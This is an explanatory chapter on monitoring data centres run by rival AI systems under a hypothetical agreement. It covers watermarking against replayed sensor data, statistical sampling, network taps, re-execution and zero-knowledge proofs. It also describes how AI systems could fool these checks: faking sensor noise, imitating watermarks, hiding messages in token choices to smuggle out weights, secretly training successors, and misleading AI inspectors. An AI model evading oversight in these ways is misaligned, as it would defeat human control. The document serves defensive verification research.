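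Small discrepancies are harder to interpret. If the electrical and heat measurements each have a standard error, or typical random error, of 1%, then at 20 megawatts the standard error is 0.2 megawatts for each measurement and about 0.28 for the difference between them. Inspectors who wanted few false alarms might ignore differences smaller than three times that, or 0.85 megawatts, which could power about 570 chips. Averaging over a month would shrink the random errors, but it would not correct for a flow meter that always reads 1% low.

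Cross-checks also require sensors that fail separately. If the electricity meter and the thermometers send their data through the same computer, an intruder on that computer can make their readings agree.

### Noise as evidence

Readings from a real sensor vary slightly even when nothing changes. If the meter reports once a second and the last two digits of each reading are effectively random, the chance that 21 readings exactly repeat the previous 21 is one in 10⁴². A program that looked for exact repeats would have exposed a loop like Stuxnet's in under a minute.

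Devices also differ in how quickly they respond to commands. *Time Constant* (2024) uses these response times to identify equipment on a water-treatment testbed. The researchers compared a motorised valve's response times with and without an added signal, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Inspectors could use the same test to compare a meter's noise this month with its noise at installation. A difference would not prove fraud, though, because noise can also change as a sensor ages.

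A party that has recorded a sensor for a year can learn its noise and generate more with the same statistics. Satchidanandan and Kumar explain that a party falsifying a sensor's reports can simulate the whole system with invented noise if it can predict every command the controller will give and knows how the equipment responds. The false reports then have the same statistics as real ones, so no test of the numbers can distinguish them.

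### A secret disturbance

Inspectors can make prediction harder by disturbing the system at random. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed this as a defence against replayed data. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, an announcement of a talk on the work, compares the attack to intruders playing back old security video. The attacker in Mo and Sinopoli's model does not know how the system works, only that it should be in a steady state.

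Their starting point was a chi-squared test, a common way to detect faults in industrial plants. A computer predicts each reading from earlier readings and from the commands it has sent. It then divides each prediction error r by s, the usual size of such errors, and adds up the squares of the latest few. With ten readings, the test statistic is

g = (r₁/s)² + (r₂/s)² + … + (r₁₀/s)².

In a healthy system g averages 10 and exceeds 23 about 1% of the time, so the operator might set the alarm at 23.

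Replayed readings often pass this test. The computer bases its predictions on the readings it receives, so it soon starts predicting the recording, which is as predictable as the live data were. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that under some stability conditions the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate, so an alarm is no more likely during a replay than during normal operation.

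Mo and Sinopoli's remedy was to add a small random signal, later called a watermark, to the commands. Suppose the inspectors control a valve in hall 3's cooling system and change the flow slightly every minute by a random amount. The water temperatures should respond to those changes. If someone replays a recording from last week, it shows the response to last week's changes instead, so the prediction errors grow and g rises. The random changes also make the cooling slightly less efficient. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) accept some loss of control performance in return for a better chance of detection.

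Satchidanandan and Kumar extended the idea to a party that invents data instead of replaying them. In their simplest model, applied here to the water temperature x, the next value is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·[u(t) + e(t)] + w(t+1).

Here u is the ordinary command, e is the secret disturbance, w is natural noise, and a and b are known numbers. The sensor reports z, which may differ from x. The inspectors calculate the part of each report that ordinary operation does not explain:

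r(t+1) = z(t+1) − a·z(t) − b·u(t).

If the sensor is honest, r consists of the effect of the disturbance plus natural noise. The inspectors therefore check that the average of r² equals their combined variance (average squared size). They also subtract b·e(t) from r and check that the remainder has the variance of natural noise alone. The table shows the results if both variances are 1 and the sensor does not know the disturbance.

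| Report | Average of r² | Average square after subtracting the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 1 |
| Simulation with ordinary noise | 1 | 2 |
| Simulation with extra noise | 2 | 3 |
| Simulation with no noise | 0 | 1 |

Each simulation fails at least one test. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, in a stable system, if a sensor passes both tests over an unlimited period, the average squared distortion in its reports must be zero. They extend the approach to systems in which all the sensors are dishonest and cooperate with one another.

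With the numbers in the table, an inspector needs about 100 readings to separate an average r² of 2 from an average of 1 with few errors. At one reading a minute, that takes less than two hours. If the disturbance had only a tenth of the variance, the same test would need about 3,000 readings, or two days. A long average would also hide brief cheating by a party that had behaved honestly for months. Satchidanandan and Kumar suggest testing short windows of recent readings instead.

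The proof assumes that the system is linear, meaning that twice the input has twice the effect, and that the natural noise follows a bell curve. A similar proof covers other noise if the disturbance has the same distribution as the noise, but this makes the fluctuations about 41% larger. A data hall where jobs start and stop at irregular times might need this second version, despite the larger fluctuations. The proof also assumes that the device adding the disturbance has not been compromised and that its signal stays secret.

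Satchidanandan and Kumar demonstrated the method in a simulation. Rubio-Hernan, Rodolfo-Mejias and Garcia-Alfaro (2017), in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested Mo and Sinopoli's version on a Lego car whose controller adjusted its speed and monitored its distance from an obstacle. An attacker on the network replaced the car's readings with false ones. Over 75 rounds of each attack, the detection rate was 40% for replayed data, 18% when the attacker had first built a simple model of the car from intercepted data, and 12% when the attacker had built a better model. The detector also flagged 1% to 1.7% of normal samples.

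The researchers suggest that inaccurate sensors may explain the low rate for replayed data. The results for modelled data are more worrying for an agreement with rival AI systems. The detector caught these attacks after 6 to 10 seconds on average, while the attacker was still synchronising its false readings with the real ones. A party that could practise this step would probably be harder to catch. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) had already shown in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* that the original test fails against a party that can work out the secret signal.

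Other experiments were more encouraging. In tests on a real-world platform, Porter, Joshi and colleagues found that dynamic watermarking consistently caught attacks that three classical detectors missed (*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, 2018). *Cyber-Secure and Safe Operation of Solar Photovoltaic Power Distribution Systems* describes tests on a 3-kilowatt solar inverter, which is more like a data centre's electrical equipment, though hall 3 draws nearly 7,000 times as much power. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) reports a trial on an autonomous vehicle but notes that the method is designed only to detect an attack. Inspectors would still have to find out what the hall had really been doing.

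Rival AI systems own the hall, so they could measure the disturbance as it happened, which the theory assumes an attacker cannot do. With an accurate model of the hall, they could calculate its response and produce false readings that imitate the power, heat, noise and trace of the watermark together. Inspectors might demand answers too quickly for a simulation, but water temperatures change slowly and the AI systems have fast computers. A direct link from a sealed sensor would be better protection, since it leaves no convenient place to insert a simulated reading. Even then, a hall training a prohibited model would pass all these tests if its readings were true.

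### When honest measurements do not add up

Measurement error can hide a violation even if nobody falsifies anything. Nuclear inspectors have this problem at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, because they cannot count it like fuel rods. They calculate a material balance instead:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 as product and waste, and has 490 left. The balance is 60 kilograms short. Someone may have stolen the missing plutonium, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off.

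The IAEA defines 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a first nuclear weapon. Its standard for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, allows for a standard error of 1% in the plutonium balance. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to extract about 8,000 kilograms a year, so the standard error there would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A shortfall of 60 kilograms could easily come from measurement error alone.

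If inspectors at Rokkasho relied on the annual balance and accepted a 5% risk of a false accusation, they would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms. Someone would need to remove 263 kilograms, about 33 significant quantities, before the inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did a similar calculation in 1990 and got about 30 significant quantities.

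In 2003 Japan's government disclosed that the country's smaller reprocessing plant, at Tokai, could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of what it had handled over 25 years. Further study found that much of this had gone into waste or decayed into another element, which reduced the shortfall to 59 kilograms. That was still more than seven significant quantities, though no evidence of theft emerged.

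More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. Rokkasho would handle about 667 kilograms in a month, and a 1% measurement error on that is 6.7 kilograms. If each month's error were independent, some would cancel out and the error for the year would be about 23 kilograms. If all twelve came from the same badly calibrated instrument, the errors would add up to 80 kilograms. This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

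In the running example, inspectors can count the chips exactly, but they have to measure how much the AI systems use them. The 100,000 declared chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. Subtracting declared work and measured idle time from that total should leave nothing, but a 1% error would be about 8.8 million chip-hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The error could therefore hide three such training runs, and the AI systems would have to hide about ten before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing from the annual balance.

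Lost computing time is also harder to investigate than lost plutonium. A plant can clean its pipes and weigh what comes out, but nobody can measure last month's computing. Inspectors would need records made at the time and a way to choose which ones to check.

### The rule of three

Suppose the AI systems record a million jobs a day, and the inspectors examine a random sample. If a fraction p of the jobs are violations, each check has a probability of 1 − p of finding nothing wrong. The probability that all n checks find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ.

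To find the largest p that is reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians often set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If 300 random checks are all clean, the inspectors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the jobs are violations. The 95% means that if 1% or more of the jobs were violations, 300 random checks would all come back clean at most 5% of the time.

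The result hardly depends on the total number of jobs, so 300 checks are about as informative for a million jobs as for a hundred thousand. Random checks therefore take little work, but a 1% violation rate across a million jobs still means 10,000 violations.

| Random checks among a million jobs | Violations ruled out with 95% confidence if all are clean | Chance of catching a single bad job |
|---|---|---|
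| 300 | about 10,000 or more | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | about 1,000 or more | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | about 300 or more | 1% |
| 100,000 | about 30 or more | 10% |

With 10,000 checks a day, the inspectors would catch a single bad job only 1% of the time, well below the 9% chance of detection needed for deterrence in the earlier example. If the AI systems ran one bad job every day for 300 days, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the AI systems could achieve with up to 300 bad jobs.

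Choosing jobs with equal probability also makes a two-second job as likely to be inspected as a month-long training run. Inspectors could instead choose random chip-hours and examine what the chip was doing then. If a prohibited run used 2% of all chip-hours, 300 such checks would almost certainly include at least one hour from that run. Splitting the run into smaller jobs would not lower that chance, though each piece might look harmless on its own.

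The rule of three also assumes that the AI systems cannot predict which records the inspectors will choose. The AI systems should hand over hashes of all their records before the inspectors choose, so that they cannot rewrite a bad one afterwards. The rule also assumes that each check is reliable. If a check detects only half of the violations it examines, 300 clean checks rule out a rate of 2%, not 1%. A sample of the records also cannot include jobs that the AI systems never recorded.

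### When most alarms are false

The calculations so far have left out false alarms. Suppose one checked job in 100,000 is a violation, and the test catches 99% of violations but also flags 0.1% of permitted jobs. Out of 10 million checked jobs, 100 would be violations, and the test would catch 99 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 permitted jobs, so only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

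At 10,000 checks a day, the inspectors would get ten false alarms daily and a real alarm about every ten days. If only one job a day among a million were bad, they would probably flag a bad job within 300 days, but by then they would also have flagged about 3,000 permitted jobs.

A second test with the same error rates, if its mistakes were independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones, so about 91% of the confirmed alarms would be real. But if both tests used the same faulty software, the second might repeat the first one's mistakes and add almost no information. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using different equipment and programs written by different teams.

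Confirming an alarm does not establish who or what caused the discrepancy, or whether it was deliberate. A memory fault may have changed a record, or the inspectors' software may have misjudged an unusual job. An intruder may have tampered with the data. One AI system may have broken the rules against the wishes of the others, or the whole group may have agreed to cheat. The group would be responsible for one disobedient member under the running agreement, but humans would probably respond differently if the group reported the member and stopped it.

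When the cause is uncertain, a cheater can blame each detected violation on a malfunction, and an honest party can come under suspicion for a real one. The two sides could agree in advance on how to investigate, perhaps by first repeating the calculation on other equipment, then checking more of the surrounding records, and finally sending inspectors to the hall. Each step would reveal more about the AI systems' work, so a false alarm would do some harm even if the accused party were cleared.

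The number of alarms can be more informative than any single alarm. In the example above, an honest party would get about one confirmed false alarm every 100 days. Five or more in 100 days would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the inspectors would have good reason to doubt a fifth report of a malfunction. They would first need to know the normal rate, probably from a trial period. A party planning to cheat later would benefit from a high rate during the trial, because its violations would then stand out less.

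Clean results are also weak evidence against a single violation. Suppose the inspectors think there is a 50% chance that the AI systems ran exactly one prohibited job among a million. They check 10,000 jobs at random with the same test and find nothing. Even if the prohibited job exists, they had a 99% chance of getting this result, so they should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 49.8%. If they had instead thought there was a 50% chance that 1% of all jobs were violations, 300 clean checks would have lowered their estimate to about 5%.

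## Designs and prototypes for monitoring declared data centres

Checking a random sample of records deters cheating only if inspectors can tell whether each sampled record is true. The most direct test for an AI job is re-execution, or running the job again to see whether it gives the recorded answer. Inspectors would need a trustworthy record of what entered and left the data centre, a copy of the model, and somewhere to run it without learning its secrets.

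Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has worked on two unusually detailed designs for monitoring declared data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies equipment for recording a data centre's traffic. A system overview by Cankaya alone, still a working draft, covers how to check the records afterwards. Both are intended for use between rival states, and nobody has built the complete system.

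### One request, from the fibre to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks the AI systems in hall 3 to draft a contract. The request arrives encrypted over an optical fibre. A gateway decrypts it and sends it through the recording equipment, which covers every cable between the data centre and the outside world. There, a device called a network tap hashes the contents of each group of data packets for the inspectors. It does the same with the answer on its way out. The tap does not interpret what it hashes, so it treats the contract the same way as the file transfers and other customers' requests in the stream.

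Only the hashes go to the inspectors. They leave through a fibre with a passive splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that some light passes from one to the other. The splitter gives the AI systems a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The AI systems also have the original traffic, so they can calculate the hashes themselves and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides record when each hash arrives, because a timestamp from the tap could contain hidden information.

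The AI systems store the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which job. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips answering requests at full capacity would send out about 1,260 petabytes in a year. Hard drives to store that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token (a word or part of a word) travels in its own 200-byte package.

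Three months later, the inspectors randomly pick one of the hashes from 1 March. They send their choice through a one-way link into a sealed room at the data centre, and the AI systems must supply the matching data, the model and its settings. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, including one trusted by the inspectors, one by the AI systems and one by a third party. Each group checks that the data match the hash, runs the request again and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then screens the job for anything the agreement prohibits. The groups compare their verdicts and release a verdict only if they agree. If the groups find nothing wrong, the inspectors learn only that the hash they chose has passed.

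If the AI systems cannot produce data that match the hash, they fail the check. A mismatch between the two answers is weaker evidence, since a fault could also cause it. If the groups of computers produce different results, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Inspectors could guess a short piece of text from its hash, as they could with the three-digit figure in the log entry. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip working for a month could guess about seven tokens of ordinary text. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each package or hashing many packages together.

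### Why no chip needs the trust of both sides

Instead of relying on a shared chip, the design lets each side use its own chips and check what comes out of the other's.

The inspectors trust the network tap to calculate the hashes, but the AI systems might suspect it of hiding messages in the exact timing or brightness of its light signals. The hashes therefore pass through a second device, which the AI systems control. It converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out new light on its own schedule. Because this device could change the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the tap for comparison.

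The AI systems could also hide messages in their outgoing traffic. Packets contain some numbers that a computer can choose freely, much like the random numbers in Simmons's signatures. The recording equipment replaces them with new random numbers, but whichever side chose the new numbers could hide its own messages in them. To prevent this, each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. If one side chose 1011 and the other 0110, they write a 1 wherever the digits differ and get 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other cannot control the result.

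The sealed room needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to examine fully. Cankaya suggests having a small, simple computer supervise each fast chip. The small computer passes on the inputs but withholds the answer that the AI systems claim to have produced. A sabotaged chip that received this answer could simply return it, so withholding it forces the chip to do the calculation.

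The shared parts, such as the splitters and the one-way links, contain no computing logic. Either side could remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

The inspectors' computers in the sealed room could still leak one bit to the inspectors by giving a deliberately wrong verdict, which would block the release. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Even a few bits could matter, since these computers handle the complete model. But the room might need only three racks of equipment, so both sides could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

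### What the guards have to do

The records are useful only if all communication passes through the tap. Cankaya relies on physical security to ensure this. Guards and cameras would watch the perimeter, the people entering the building and the cables to the taps. Sensors would look for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and filters would stop messages from leaving through the power lines. He thinks limiting hidden communication to less than a kilobit per second is much more achievable than eliminating it. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model out of the building would take about 250 years, but a short message could be sent in a second.

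A more basic difficulty is that rival AI systems could use the results of secret computing without taking them out of the data centre. As Cankaya and colleagues explain, a tap at the edge of a data centre stops such results from leaving but does not directly prevent the computing. That would be a serious obstacle for a government, whose officials are outside the building and want to use the results. Rival AI systems are already inside, where they could train a successor in hall 3 and let it work on improving itself. Re-execution would probably expose the successor if it answered customers under the name of a declared model, but the successor could avoid answering them.

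Inspectors would therefore need evidence from inside as well. They could tap the network between the chips. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, updated in April 2026, estimates that this would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, compared with less than 0.01% for taps at the edge. The traffic inside is so heavy that inspectors might be able to capture only random samples. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper cables, and a passive splitter cannot copy the signals they carry. Cankaya expects taps for copper to be expensive and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

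Inspectors could also check the computers' memory by filling all the free space with random data and then demanding pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If a hidden model were using some of that space, the computer could not hold all the data and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere. Fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about 0.1 for a computer reading its own memory. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory in a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling the disks would take hours. The engineering firm Amodo Design has run early experiments, but Cankaya knows of nobody who has shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

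Inspectors could also try to account for every hour of chip time. A power meter alone gives only a rough figure because, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains, the operator controls the clock speeds, idle states and number formats, which all affect how much computing it gets from a given amount of electricity. The analysis also has to assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that inspectors can set a much tighter limit on hidden computing once they can rerun the declared work.

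Power meters may be more useful for recognising the regular rhythm of training than for measuring the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm. In simulated data centres, it caught within a day most of the training runs hidden among declared requests, even when the operator tried various ways to disguise them.

Measurements on real hardware gave a more limited result. One of the scores in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* flagged undeclared non-AI work on a chip 99.8% of the time. But that work, honest training and hidden training all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score could show that work was undeclared but not what kind of work it was. Frontier training also uses many chips at once, which a test on individual chips does not reproduce.

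### When the same job gives a different answer

Re-execution is complicated because AI chips often give different answers when they repeat the same computation. They round numbers, so the result depends on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same thing happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

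The order in which a chip adds numbers often depends on how many requests it is processing together (the batch size). A tiny difference in the result can change which token the model picks, and that changes the text from which it generates every later token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model, set to choose the most likely token every time, answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

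Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to check answers despite this. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. If inspectors know the seed, they can feed the recorded text into their own copy of the model and see which token it would have chosen at each point. More than 98% of the tokens match exactly. When one does not, the inspectors measure how far the recorded token was from being chosen. Ordinary rounding differences usually produce a small gap, while cheating tends to produce a larger one. Since the inspectors already have the whole text, they can check all of it in one pass, which can be three to five times as efficient as generating it.

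The researchers tested three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens in each of nine configurations, and set the false alarm rate at 1%. When an operator had secretly used a version of the model that was cheaper to run because its internal numbers were rounded to four bits, the method detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change that reduced the model's working memory.

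It worked less well on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest data came from two types of chip. The normal variation was then so wide that the basic test could not reliably detect a 10% increase in the randomness setting. It also missed a fault that replaced 1% of the choices with a coin toss between the two most likely tokens. Other ways of combining the scores caught both, as did using the same chips and software as the operator. Inspectors would therefore have a strong reason to keep a few of every type of chip the AI systems use.

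These experiments mostly concern a company that saves money by running a worse model than it advertises. With rival AI systems, hidden messages are the larger worry, because any difference that inspectors tolerate leaves the systems some choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, based on related experiments by Roy Rinberg and others, that such messages could still carry about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, AI systems using 200,000 busy chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

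Eliminating the tolerance would close this channel, and a laboratory study from June 2026 suggests that this is possible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of the variation is not random. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the model, the division of work between chips and the batch size stayed the same, even on different physical chips. The exceptions were some models that used particular software to handle compressed integers. That software let parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

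He then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. He tested it on Qwen3 4B, a small language model. In one test of the part of the model that relates words to each other, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from the real chip. If this works for larger models, the inspectors would not need to own or trust the types of chip the AI systems use.

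Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests to a much larger model would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1% of its jobs. One day's checking at that rate would need about three server processors, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating the chips. He calculated these figures rather than measuring them, because he has not yet built an efficient version of the program.

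The rounding can even help expose hidden work. If the AI systems secretly added a request to a batch, the rounding of the declared requests would usually change, and re-execution with the declared batch size would give a different result. But when the model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference to the output, and when it was writing, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave the same result. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives the same answer at any batch size, which makes re-execution easier but removes this way of detecting hidden requests.

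A third approach avoids the rounding problem by using whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on ordinary processors and AI chips. With a model that outlines objects in images, the whole-number version's chosen outline matched the usual version's in all 65,536 pixels. However, the paper compares the method's speed only with that of its own slow reference program, not with the optimised software that data centres use. AI systems might not accept this approach if it made their models much slower.

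Even a perfect match shows only that the declared model gave the recorded answer. Someone would still have to decide whether the job was allowed. Software can check a model against an approved list, but recognising work on self-improvement requires understanding what the text means. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, and cites a prototype by Hausenloy and Li that used power, memory and temperature readings to try to tell training from ordinary use. An AI inspector that read the jobs themselves could encounter instructions that the inspected party had written to mislead it.

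### Why training is harder to check

An answer depends only on the model and the request, so inspectors can check it on its own, but each training step depends on the result of the previous one. To re-run step 50,000, inspectors need the exact model from the end of step 49,999, plus the data and settings for the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, that snapshot could take more than 10 terabytes. Small rounding differences also carry over from one step to the next.

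Training uses more of the operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya did not test training, but he notes that reproducible alternatives exist and that leading developers already prefer them. A large training run is also spread across thousands of chips, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or capture the enormous flow of updates between its parts.

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves snapshots during training and a checker reruns some of the training between them. Because of rounding, the checker had to accept small differences between its results and the snapshots. Other researchers later used this allowance to construct false records that passed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists detecting such records as an unsolved problem for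 its own version of the approach.

The boundary between training and answering is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and is then adjusted according to how good they were. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, and this can look like ordinary use. Inspectors would have to find out whether someone later used the answers to change a model.

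It might be easier to make large training runs impractical than to recognise them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. At the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 128 chips would send about 51 megabytes of text and packaging per second. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters would take about 11 hours, while a normal training step takes seconds or minutes.

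Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code or data, which the AI systems might welcome. But developers are finding ways to train models with fewer and smaller updates, which Scher and Thiergart call one of the main difficulties for verification. A group of 128 chips could also train a small model on its own.

### Other ways to check a declaration

Some researchers prefer to have the chips themselves produce the evidence. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and signs a statement about what it ran. Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. In October 2025, researchers extracted the secret signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed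 physical access to the machines, which rival AI systems would always have.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, add a separate secure processor next to each AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it can communicate with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. A company might accept this as a condition of a sale, but rival AI systems would be running on hardware that a false alarm could destroy, and they might see the secure processor as a weapon. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of verification equipment for enforcement.

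Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the sealed room. The AI systems would prove mathematically that a particular model had turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the model's internal numbers. The most widely used methods would still require them to reveal its general design. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion internal numbers.

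Karvonen and colleagues call current proof methods impractical and quote an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate pass for every token, but Cankaya points out that one pass can cover about 2,000 tokens, so a completed answer of that length would need only one proof. By his calculation, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, inspectors could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of requests were false. His approach seems right for checking finished records. However, zkLLM works with whole numbers, so its results differ slightly from the original computation, and nobody has shown how to reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof.

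Proofs of training are much further behind. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The largest language models have tens of thousands of times as many and train for many thousands of steps.

Direct access is the oldest method and needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that it can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Direct access would also expose more to inspectors than any of the other methods.

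| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge taps and re-execution | A sampled job gave the recorded output | Hashes and a verdict | Taps under 0.01% of the data centre's cost, plus a sealed room | Taps: specification and a small simulation. Re-execution: laboratory tests |
| Self-reporting chips | Which code ran, or what a chip's memory contained | The agreed report, if the chip is secure | Added processors or new chips | Enclaves: in commercial use. FlexHEGs: in development |
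| Zero-knowledge proofs | A fixed model gave an output, or a training step followed the rules | Usually the model's general design | 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model | Laboratory tests, with training limited to small models |
| Direct access | How many chips there are, and whatever else inspectors can examine | Potentially a great deal | Staff, and the loss of secrecy | Long use in arms control |

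### How ready the designs are

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. They thought one version of FlexHEG could be ready in less than two years, including testing, and then added to existing chips. Physical inspections could begin immediately. They concluded that verification was probably feasible even if governments needed it very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries.

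Researchers have since tested re-execution in the laboratory, but not the recording equipment. Cankaya and colleagues tested part of their design in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that higher speed, and stock exchanges already use network taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Specialists would then have to attack it, and even if a data centre's operators tolerated the device for a month, it would still need much more work before two enemies could rely on it.

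Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and identified six "largely independent" layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own if governments fully developed it. Baker and colleagues say that the layers based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, while the technical ones can probably be evaded until there is substantial progress.

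Rival AI systems' data centres may have no employees. The layers closest to being ready would then mostly disappear, and inspectors would depend on equipment that still needs development.

A third assessment, published in July 2025 by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, introduced "digital perimeters" that commit an operator to all the traffic of a cluster. The edge taps described above build on this idea. All three assessments mainly concern agreements between states and deal more with computing than with research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is closer to the limit on self-improvement. It lists 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research, and only one group of them concerns the use of declared chips. The researchers ranked the methods within each group by informally judging their costs and benefits, so the list is a guide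 to what to test first.

Better equipment alone would not persuade anyone to install it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it. Two governments might accept those risks because each would inspect the other on similar terms. The AI systems in the running example, however, would have to put complete copies of their models into a room with computers that humans had programmed, and let human guards surround the machines the systems run on. Before agreeing, they would want proof that the room did not leak information, and nobody has yet built one for them to test.

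## Searching for undeclared computing and hidden capability gains

The equipment in those designs would monitor five data centres. If the AI systems also controlled 50,000 chips in a converted warehouse, the taps, meters and sealed room could all work perfectly without detecting them. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, as a separate goal from accounting for known ones.

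Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention goes to controlling known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute, because smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

Searching for rival AI systems' sites has one advantage over searching a hostile state. In the running example the AI systems hold five sites, and human governments control the rest of the world, so police can enter a suspicious warehouse without asking the AI systems. A hidden site would need human helpers, or chips that the AI systems had rented under a false name or broken into. Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so strict customer checks at a few firms would cover much of the rental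 market. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI.)

### Following the chips

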